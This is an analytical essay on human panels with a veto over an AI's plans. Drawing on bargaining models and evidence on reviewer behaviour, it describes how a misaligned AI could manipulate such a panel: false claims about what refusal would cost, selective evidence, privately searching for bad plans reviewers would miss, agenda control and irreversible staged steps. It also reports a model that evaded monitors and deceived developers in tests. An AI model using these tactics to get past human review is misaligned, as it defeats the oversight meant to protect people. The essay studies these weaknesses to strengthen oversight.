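The panel's decision depends on what its members believe would happen if they refused, even if that belief is false. Suppose their ideal is 3, and the AI convinces them that refusing would lead to −4 when it would really leave things at 0. They approve 10 and end up 7 points from their ideal instead of 3, so the veto hasn't protected them from an outcome worse than refusal. The AI can also raise the highest proposal they will accept by showing them selective evidence about what they should want. In the model in *Persuasion in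 Veto Bargaining* (2023), someone who is unsure of her ideal, with a status quo of 0, accepts anything up to twice the ideal's expected value. Evidence that raised the expected value from 3 to 5 would be enough to get 10 approved.

A second member with different aims can help. If her ideal is 2 and either member can refuse, the limit falls from 6 to 4. The AI proposes 4, which leaves the new member no better off than under the status quo but brings the original member within 1 point of her ideal. A third member with an ideal of 2.5 would not lower the limit further.

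The voting rule matters for the same reason. Suppose the seven members' ideals are 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The AI can get 6 approved under majority rule, 4 if it needs five approvals, 3 if it needs six, and 2 if it needs all seven. Requiring six approvals is best for the middle member, whose ideal is 3. But if one member's ideal were 0, she would refuse any change, so requiring all seven approvals would leave the others with the status quo.

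An AI that shared the panel's aims would not exploit the proposer's advantage. If its ideal were also 3, it would propose 3. If its ideal were 4, it would propose 4, and the members would lose only 1 point compared with their own ideal. The more the AI's aims differ from the panel's, the more the panel needs protection from that advantage.

### Searching for a plan that passes

An AI with different aims could also look for bad plans that the panel would approve by mistake. Under the single-refusal rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, each bad plan has a 1.4% chance of passing. If the AI submitted fifty bad plans and the panel's verdicts on them were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%.

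Real attempts would not be independent. If all fifty plans had the same fault, members who noticed it once would probably notice it again. In the extreme case, the panel would give the same verdict every time, and the AI's overall chance of success would remain 1.4%. Repeated bad plans would also make the members more suspicious. But the AI could learn from each refusal. If each one made the next plan 10% more likely to pass, the AI would have a 56% chance of success over twenty attempts, compared with 25% if it learned nothing.

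The panel can count the plans it receives, but not those the AI considers and discards in private. Suppose the AI can predict the panel's verdicts fairly well. It recognises 90% of the bad plans the panel would approve, and wrongly expects approval for 10% of those the panel would refuse. Out of 100,000 bad plans, the panel would approve 1,400. The AI would expect 11,120 to pass, including 1,260 of those 1,400. A bad plan that the AI expects to pass therefore has an 11% chance of approval, about eight times the original rate of 1.4%. If the AI submitted three such plans, the chance of at least one being approved would be about 30%, compared with 4% if it chose bad plans at random.

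Searching for plans that the panel will approve becomes dangerous when the AI prefers bad ones, perhaps because they give it more control. Among 1,000 ordinary plans, this panel would approve 589 good ones and 1.4 bad ones, so an AI that picked an approvable plan at random would rarely pick a bad one. An AI that prefers bad plans can pass over hundreds of good ones to find the one bad plan that the members would misjudge.

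The organisers' practice plans could therefore make a panel look safer than it is. Thirty plans with ordinary faults would measure only how often members miss ordinary faults. To measure how well the panel resists bad plans selected to win its approval, the organisers would need someone, probably with the help of another AI, to search for bad practice plans that these particular members would approve.

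### Why a wary panel might refuse good plans

A panel that can't fully evaluate a plan can still reasonably be suspicious of why the AI chose it. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) show in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* that such suspicion can block agreement even when the two sides mostly want the same things.

In their example, each possible plan benefits the proposer by an amount *x* and the responder by 2 − *x*. The values of *x* are random, with an average of 1, and 86% of plans benefit both sides. Suppose the responder can never evaluate a plan, so the proposer always offers its favourite. If it has *K* plans to choose from, the average value of *x* for its favourite is

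1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

With three plans this is 1.83, so the responder gains on average by accepting. With four it is 2.08, so she would do better to refuse every plan.

The researchers then give the proposer eight plans and the responder a 25% chance of being able to evaluate the one offered. The proposer doesn't know whether the responder can evaluate it. About 84% of the time, the proposer offers a plan that benefits both sides, but a responder who can't evaluate the plan accepts only 17% of the time. Overall, 34% of proposals pass. If the responder always accepted plans she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would too often offer ones that benefited only itself. It would have no reason to offer those if she always refused.

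The proposer's average benefit is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10. If someone drew one of the eight plans at random instead, the responder could safely accept it without checking, and the proposer's average would rise to 0.90 and the responder's to 1.03. A panel's organisers could try this by asking the AI for a list of plans and drawing one. But the AI might list eight versions of its favourite, so someone else would have to check that the list was representative.

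Both sides can also benefit when the responder is more likely to be able to evaluate the plan, because more proposals then pass. So an honest AI has its own reason to want a panel with expert staff.

### Limits on resubmission

Limiting resubmissions gives the AI fewer chances to win approval by luck or learn from refusals. It doesn't stop the AI from privately searching for the plan most likely to pass. It can also strengthen the AI's bargaining position, since panel members who will see only one plan can't hold out for a better one.

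*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) examines what happens when a proposer doesn't know the ideal outcome of the side with the veto and can make a new offer after every refusal. If both sides are patient, two very different patterns are possible. In one, the proposer starts with a demanding offer and quickly compromises, so the side with the veto usually gets close to its ideal.

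In the other, called leapfrogging, the proposer starts with a much more modest offer. Suppose the status quo is 0, the AI's ideal is 10, and the panel's ideal is either 4 or 6. The AI thinks 6 is much more likely.

- The AI first offers a plan at about 2. A panel whose ideal is 4 accepts, because it expects the AI to offer only 10 afterwards, and it would rather keep the status quo than accept that.
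- A panel whose ideal is 6 refuses, since 10 is no further from its ideal than 2 is. From the refusal, the AI learns which panel it is facing and can insist on 10.

If the AI had offered 8, either panel would have accepted. The panel whose ideal is 6 would then have been 2 points from its ideal instead of 4. More opportunities to refuse can therefore leave a panel worse off, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

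The organisers can control some of what the AI learns. The researchers' model also covers a committee if the proposer learns only whether its plan passed. If the AI saw the number of votes or the members' reasons, it could more easily find the limit of what they would accept. But an AI that shared the members' aims would need those reasons to write a better plan. As a compromise, the staff could report specific faults, such as the poisoned aquifer, without revealing how close the vote was or who objected.

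### A choice among several plans

The AI might offer several plans if it doesn't know what the panel will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives conditions under which the proposer does best by offering every option between the status quo and its own ideal. On the grain scale, the AI would then offer everything from 0 to 10, and the panel would choose 3.

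The AI might keep intermediate plans on offer if it considered low ideals more likely than high ones, or if it disliked risk enough. Removing the plans between 2 and 4, for example, would push a panel with an ideal of 2.5 down to 2 and one with an ideal of 3.5 up to 4. If the first panel is more likely, an AI that prefers higher-numbered plans loses on average by removing them. The panel benefits because the AI doesn't know its ideal.

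A very capable AI might soon learn what the members want, especially if it has spent months explaining the plan to them. Once it knows that their ideal is 3, it does best by offering 6 as the only option, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Kartik and colleagues also find that a proposer offers less choice when it expects the other side's aims to be closer to its own, because it has less reason to fear a veto.

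Requiring the AI to submit three plans would not solve this, because it could offer 6, 8 and 10, knowing that the panel would choose 6. Three plans also wouldn't necessarily make a wary panel more trusting. In the cherry-picking model, a menu can help both sides if it includes enough of the available plans, but the panel can be less likely to accept a plan from a narrow menu than to accept a single proposal.

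Competition between proposers would be more useful. If one AI offered 6, another could win approval with 5, then the first could offer 4, and so on down to 3. This works only if each AI would rather win with a compromise than see the other's plan approved. Two copies of the same model, both with an ideal of 10, would have no reason to compete, so they could both offer 6 or worse.

### Amendments and smaller steps

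If the members could amend the plan from 6 to 3, the AI's advantage would disappear. But they would be steering the outcome, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, and they would need to understand what their amendment did. Removing the clause that gives a company permanent control might also remove the company's reason to deliver the grain. The members could ask the AI to rewrite the plan, but they would again depend on what it offered.

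The AI could also offer the plan in stages. Suppose the rules allow no single step to move more than 1 point along the grain scale. From a status quo of *a*, the panel accepts a step up to *b* only if *b* is at most 6 − *a*. The step limit means *b* is also at most *a* + 1. Adding the two conditions gives 2*b* ≤ 7, so the AI can't get beyond 3.5, compared with 6 in a single unrestricted step.

This works because everyone on the panel has the same ideal and there is only one issue to decide. With several issues and majority rule, the AI may be able to lead the members to an outcome that none of them wants. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows how. The table gives an example with three members and four outcomes, where Z is the status quo.

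| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | W | X | Y | Z |
| Member 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Member 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Member 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The AI makes three proposals in turn. After each one, the members decide by majority vote whether it replaces the current option, and the option left after the third vote takes effect. The AI proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass. The members end up with W, although they would all rather have kept Z.

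Members 1 and 3 approve Y in the first vote even though they know it will lead to W. If they refused, the AI could use the other two votes to get X, and they prefer W to X. The same preference decides the second and third votes. Under the single-refusal rule, any member could have kept Z by refusing every proposal.

A proposer can provably get its favourite outcome in this way, or come very close to it, in a wide range of problems. Under majority rule with at least three separate issues, this holds for almost any set of ideals, given enough rounds. If the proposer can also shift benefits freely between members, it can get everything from a panel of seven within three rounds under majority rule, four if each proposal needs five approvals, and seven if it needs six. The result does not hold if any member has a veto.

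The proposer's power also depends on whether there is a deadline. In earlier models that the researchers discuss, a proposer has much less power when members can reconsider the outcome indefinitely. Chen and Ordeshook (1998) similarly found that when agreement must be unanimous and proposals can continue forever, controlling the agenda need not bring an overwhelming advantage. A panel should therefore be wary if the AI insists that everything must be settled by a certain date.

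Each step also has to be reversible in practice. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. If voters approved the demolition as a separate first step, they would then have to choose between an expensive new bridge and no bridge at all. A panel might likewise approve a modest step to 2 on the grain scale, then find that farmers had already sold their own stores and that stopping there would cause a collapse to −4. The panel would then accept anything up to 10.

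### Improving the result of a refusal

The organisers can also reduce the AI's advantage by making refusal less harmful. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may be better off if an official can raise some taxes without asking them. Refusing the official's proposal then leaves them with a basic service, so they don't have to accept an excessive budget to avoid having none. In Oregon, for example, a formula based on spending in 1916 set the amount each school district could raise without a vote.

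Before the panel met, the organisers could similarly agree on a limited famine relief programme that would go ahead whatever the panel decided. If this moved the status quo from 0 to 2, the highest plan the panel would accept would fall from 6 to 4. People would need to run the programme without relying on the AI, since otherwise it could make refusal harmful again by threatening to withdraw its help.

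## How often people with a veto use it

A better fallback makes refusing a plan less harmful, but the members still have to be willing to refuse. The figures for the example panel assume that each member reads every plan with the same care and votes against the ones she doubts. Records show how often courts, presidents and others refuse proposals they have the power to block, but not how often they should have refused.

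### Refusal rates

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probably comes closest to a final-approval panel. Its judges decide in secret whether federal agencies may wiretap or search people they suspect of working for foreign powers, and they nearly always hear only the government's side. Clarke reports in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the judges denied eleven of the 33,900 requests agencies made between 1979 and 2012. Judges who hear wiretap applications in ordinary criminal cases deny them about as rarely. Reggie Walton, then the surveillance court's presiding judge, enclosed figures with his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* showing that they denied five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012.

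American presidents vetoed 434 bills from 1945 to 1992, about 2% of those Congress passed, according to the political scientist Charles Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills passed when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. An overall rate can hide such a difference because trivial bills outnumber important ones. Most of Grover Cleveland's 304 first-term vetoes, for example, blocked benefits for individual veterans.

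A bill needs the British monarch's agreement to become an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia. She did so on her ministers' advice, so it was hardly a personal veto.

Claude Code is a programming tool in which Anthropic's AI runs commands on the user's computer, traditionally after asking permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans the AI presents.

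| Who decides | Period | Proposals | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court, final applications | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 11 | 0.03% |
| Judges, criminal wiretaps | 2008–2012 | 13,593 | 5 | 0.04% |
| US presidents, bills | 1945–1992 | about 22,000 | 434 | about 2% |
| British Crown, bills | since 1708 | many thousands | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Code users, single actions | 2026 | – | – | 3% |
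| Claude Code users, whole plans | 2026 | – | – | 39% |

The last figure is encouraging for a panel, which, like the programmers, would review a whole plan. But a programmer who rejects a plan can ask for another within a minute, so many of those rejections are probably requests for a small change.

Research ethics boards, which decide whether scientists may carry out studies on people, are harder to place in the table. The Health Research Authority's *New report shows levels of public involvement* (2026) counts 3,801 studies that British committees approved in 2025. Calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of studies the committees rejected and the number applicants withdrew after a discouraging reply.

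### What a low rate can mean

Clarke thinks the surveillance court's approval rate is poor evidence of whether the court is a rubber stamp. Critics treat the rate as proof that it is, but the government chooses what to submit. Its lawyers have reason to avoid weak applications, because each one takes time and losing repeatedly before the same few judges is embarrassing. After thousands of cases, they also know what the judges will accept. When they aren't sure, a member of the court's staff tells them the judge's first reaction to a draft, and they can improve the application or drop it before filing.

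Walton had begun to count these quiet changes. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, suspected that neither the critics nor the court's defenders were entirely right. He noted that critics could still object to the 76% that went through unchanged, though that is far below 99%.

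Since then the public has had two sets of figures. A 2015 law requires a yearly count of what the judges granted, modified and denied, published in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Department of Justice (2026) gives both sets for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. In the second set, which counts the drafts that came before, the court received 257 proposals for surveillance or searches, granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The refusal rate for 2025 is therefore zero by the first count and 1.2% by the second, and by the second count 39% of proposals were not granted as written.

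Those changes are good evidence that the judges read what they are given, but not that it is true. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) audited 29 applications that the court had approved between 2015 and 2019, comparing them with the FBI's supporting files. The department then reviewed the applications and told the court of 209 errors, four of which it considered material. A panel could likewise question an AI closely, get a third of its plan rewritten, and still approve a plan whose description was false.

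A veto can also have an effect when nobody uses it. *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron, 2000) reports that under divided government, presidents constantly threaten to veto important bills, and Congress often makes concessions in response. If the president vetoes an important bill, Congress often passes a milder version. Cameron argues that the largest effect may come before any threat, when members of Congress leave out of a bill whatever they expect the president to reject. He can't measure that effect directly, because every American president has had the veto.

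On this account, an actual veto means the two sides disagreed and at least one of them misjudged something. Two vetoes Trump issued on 29 December 2025 roughly fit. Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* records that both bills had passed without a roll-call vote in either chamber. One would have enlarged land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida, and Trump objected to its cost and to the tribe's resistance to his immigration policy. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports that the House then voted 248 to 177 and 236 to 188 to override the vetoes, short of the two-thirds it needed. People with a veto may refuse for reasons that have little to do with the proposal, so even a high refusal rate wouldn't prove that a panel was catching bad plans.

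The Crown's record has a different explanation from the president's, because Parliament doesn't soften its bills for fear of a veto. Everyone regards royal assent as a formality. A veto threat works only if the proposer believes it. A president can make his threats believable by vetoing bills early in his term, but a panel that meets once has no chance to do this.

A panel's refusal rate can reveal little about how well it catches bad plans. Suppose one in a hundred of the AI's plans is bad. Under majority rule with independent errors, the example panel refuses about 12 plans in 1,000 and catches nearly all of the bad ones. A panel that refused 12 plans in 1,000 at random would have the same refusal rate but catch only about one bad plan in eighty. If the AI could predict the members' verdicts perfectly and submitted only plans they would pass, the panel would never refuse anything, whether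 the plans were good or bad.

### Missing what is rare

People who rarely find a problem may be more likely to miss one when it appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

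Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had fallen into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" key. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later used images more like X-rays of luggage and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Professionals show the effect too. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer.

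Wolfe and his colleagues concluded that people see just as well when targets are rare, but demand more evidence before they report one. This is partly sensible, since a doubtful shape is less likely to be a bomb when bombs are rare, and it reduces false alarms. But if missing a target would do great harm, searchers should still err towards reporting it, and several attempts to get people to do so failed.

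Suppose bad plans become ten times rarer, falling from one in ten to one in a hundred, and each panel member's miss rate rises in the same proportion as the volunteers' did, from 20% to 37.5%. A majority of seven independent members would then approve 24% of bad plans instead of 3.3%. Over 1,000 plans, the panel would approve an average of 2.4 bad plans instead of 3.3. The world would be slightly safer than when bad plans were common, but the panel would be much less reliable at catching a bad plan when one did appear.

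Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from pictures viewed for a few seconds to plans studied for months. A panel member who knows that one mistake could be permanent has a strong reason to keep looking. The experiments are more relevant if the same people also approve an AI's smaller projects all year and find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In 2026 the company had an outside firm test this on 1,053 paid professionals doing a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of the participants, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

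An automated classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, which is well below their overall rate. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them. And those who reached their fiftieth request may have clicked through requests quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the researchers knew which command was dangerous, so they could measure how often testers rejected it, which the 97% approval rate could not show.

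Tired reviewers sometimes give up the veto altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session this way or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. The team in Cederborg's story switched off its judge because it distrusted the veto, but people can give up a veto simply because the requests are a nuisance.

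A panel that reviews one large plan avoids most of this, unless the review consists of thousands of small approvals. If the AI splits the plan into 3,000 clauses and asks members to initial each one, the clause that matters may come after 2,000 harmless ones. Staff could sort the clauses first, so that members spend their time on the few that would be hardest to reverse.

### Deferring to the machine

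People also let a machine's mistakes through for reasons other than fatigue. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually reliable. On six occasions the computer failed to point out a problem. Students who had its help noticed 59% of these problems, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

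Expertise reduces this deference but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists classified mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

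Two studies from 2025 suggest that neither training nor a formal duty to oversee is enough to make people reliably reject bad AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73% overall, compared with 85% for the others. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. They were about as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair.

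All of these people could have overruled the machine. But in most of the experiments, deferring was a reasonable habit because the advice was usually good. By the time an AI proposes a plan for the world, it may have given the panel's members years of excellent advice on everything else, which would give them a stronger reason to defer than any of these subjects had.

### The cost of saying no

Refusing a proposal may also hurt the person who refuses it. Cameron describes research by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, who studied presidents' popularity from 1956 to 1992 and found that major vetoes under divided government lowered it. Congress sometimes passes a popular bill just before an election because it expects the president to veto the bill and wants voters to see that happen.

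The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in freezing weather because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. NASA officials objected strongly. In a private discussion, one of the company's managers then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and by the end of the evening the managers and NASA officials were treating that as a reason to launch. The managers withdrew the advice against launching, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

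A panel member could face the same pressure. If she refuses a plan to end a famine, people will know that she voted no and who is still hungry, but if she approves it and it goes wrong thirty years later, she will share the blame with six colleagues and the AI.

Outside pressure can also make a panel more likely to use its veto. Critics often argue that drug regulators are too cautious, because the public notices patients harmed by an approved drug but not those who died waiting for a good one. Whether a panel would rather risk approving a bad plan or vetoing a good one will therefore depend partly on which mistake outsiders are likely to see. For a plan of this size, the organisers can do little to reduce that pressure beyond keeping the ballot secret.

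### The refusal on submarine B-59

People who trust the judgement of a single dissenter often cite Vasily Arkhipov. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships used small explosive charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, launching the torpedo needed three officers to agree, and Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by refusing when the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer were in favour.

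The record supports only part of that account. The main source for what happened on the submarine is Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appeared decades later. He remembered the heat, the bad air and the explosions, and an exhausted Savitsky shouting that they would sink the Americans and ordering his men to ready the torpedo. He said Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a two-to-one vote, and other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of his story.

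Arkhipov gave his own account in 1997, the year before he died. He focused on the moments after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired close by. He explained that a captain might have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. He did not say he had cast a deciding vote. The surviving accounts also conflict over what the submarines' commanders had been told about firing without an order from Moscow.

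It therefore seems likely that Savitsky, the frightened captain, came too close to using a nuclear weapon, and that discussion with calmer colleagues helped to stop him. It is uncertain whether the outcome depended on Arkhipov, but he had advantages that a panel's organisers might copy. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and equal in rank to Savitsky, so he could disagree without defying a superior. The proposal also had a flaw that was easy to explain, and nobody cleverer than the officers was defending it.

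B-59 is also only one case, and people remember it because nothing happened. Estimating how often a lone doubter prevails requires knowing how many others gave way. *Challenger* is one of the few such cases that an inquiry later reconstructed.

### Planting bad plans

The surest way to find out whether reviewers would refuse a bad proposal is to send them one. Airport X-ray software routinely does something similar by inserting a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag and displaying a message if the screener misses it. The airport learns how often its screeners miss such images, and the screeners see more threats than they would in real luggage alone, which may improve their judgement. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues found that short periods in which targets were common, with immediate feedback, helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again.

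Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented companies and applied to ethics boards for permission to test products on people, as Kutz told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). One product was a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc. *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, in The Scientist, reports that the investigators based it on a real product that regulators had withdrawn after it harmed patients. Two of three boards rejected the study, with comments that included "awful" and "a piece of junk" (American Medical News, 2009). The third board approved it unanimously, and nobody there had checked the data. Three boards are too few to estimate a rate, but that approval showed more about the third board than a list of its past decisions could have.

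With planted plans, unlike the practice plans described earlier, the panel's members wouldn't know they were being tested. They would have to believe that any plan they saw might be carried out, which is difficult to arrange if they expect to see only one real plan ever. Planting plans would also take a lot of work. The Health Research Authority used to organise exercises in which English ethics committees debated a shared scenario, and it found that suitable scenarios were hard to choose and the process was long. In late 2023 it tried a simpler online survey instead.

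The number of planted plans limits what the organisers can learn. If a panel refuses thirty out of thirty, the organisers can be 95% confident that its miss rate for plans of that kind is below about 9.5%, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 refusals in a row. Thirty planted plans would reveal little about whether the example panel's errors were independent, because even if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would have about a two-in-three chance of refusing all thirty under the single-refusal rule.

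A larger problem is that whoever plants a fault has to know what it is. Airports can insert a picture of a bomb because somebody knows what a bomb looks like. But these pictures don't measure how screeners would cope with a determined opponent. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those teams chose their own methods, but they were still limited to methods that people can think of.

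An AI more capable than the testers could hide a fault in a plan in a way that none of them would think of, so they can't write such a plan themselves. They could ask another very capable AI to write one, but then they would have to trust what it said about the fault and whether the plan contained any others. If the panel approved the plan, the testers couldn't be sure whether its members had missed a real fault or there was none to find. The physicists who marked GPT-6 Astra had a milder version of this problem when several of their own reference answers turned out to be wrong.

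Testers can partly assess such a panel by trying a smaller version of the arrangement. In a method that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, now called sandwiching, non-experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do about a subject, and experts who know more than the AI mark the result. A panel of generalists could review an AI's plan for a hospital or a water system while specialists looked for what the panel had missed. Repeating this with stronger AIs would show how quickly the panel's miss rate rises as the gap in ability widens. Testers would then have to extend that trend to a gap at which no specialist could mark the answers. As AI improves, there are also fewer subjects in which experts still know more than the AI.

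## Panels that can stop an AI release today

No panel now rules on an AI's plan for the world, so nobody can study how such a panel behaves. The closest existing example is a small group that can stop a company from releasing a new AI model. OpenAI has had such a group since 2024. In September 2026 the company released one very capable model, and 25 days later it held back the next.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

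OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and policy staff. One of the five, John Schulman, had proposed that AI systems ask a human before any consequential action. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

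In September 2024 the committee became an independent committee of the board, without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony

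The company's leadership briefs the panel on the safety evaluations for each major release. Together with the full board, the panel can delay a release until their concerns are addressed.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business so that it could raise money more easily. Their agreements with the company put safety decisions ahead of financial ones. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and can attend the for-profit board's meetings, though he is not a member. California's agreement names only him and the state's attorney general.

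Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". O'Brien describes this power more strongly, as authority to halt a release. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, said he was cautiously optimistic, but that nobody yet knew whether the commitments would affect the company's actions.

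### Stopping a release and approving one

Judging by OpenAI's documents, a release seems to go ahead unless the company's committee steps in, whereas a final-approval panel has to say yes before anything happens. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also leaves the final decision to the leadership.

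The difference matters most for a panel with an even number of members. These documents don't include a voting rule for the committee, but Delaware law normally lets a board committee act by a majority of the members present. Suppose four members attend, with the error rates of the example panel and independent errors. If three must vote to stop a release, a tie allows the release, and the panel misses 18% of bad models, only slightly better than one person deciding alone. If three must vote to approve a release, a tie blocks it, and the panel misses only 2.7% of bad models, but it also blocks 5.2% of good models instead of 0.4%.

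With five members present and voting, both rules have a miss rate of 5.8%. But a member who is absent or abstains makes a release more likely under the first rule and less likely under the second.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The committee's hardest known case came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

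OpenAI was also rewriting that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. A day earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Both matters affect a committee that hears about a model mainly from the company, because the company also writes the standard the model has to meet.

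On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by citing better test results and stronger protections against misuse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also admits that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The overview doesn't mention the committee, so it doesn't show whether the members approved the release, objected, or were only briefed.

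Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute published less favourable results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use.

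The two sets of results came from different tests, and both could be accurate. But a committee that had seen only the first set would have had a much more favorable view of the model. The five experts who checked the Yang–Mills proof avoided this problem by writing their own tests.

No government could have refused the release either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that American agencies examined the model under a voluntary scheme that rules out mandatory official approval. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the US government had not asked for any changes.

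### Paul Christiano joins

Six days after the release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee, which would have five members if the earlier four all stayed. He had argued in 2022 that checking work is usually much easier than producing it, and the committee's job depends on that being true.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He calls these figures subjective. He worries most that AI could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while current training gives AI agents a motive to seek power and cover their tracks. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to make the risk acceptable, but he thinks OpenAI could reduce it a good deal. He hopes to contribute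 technical expertise to the committee.

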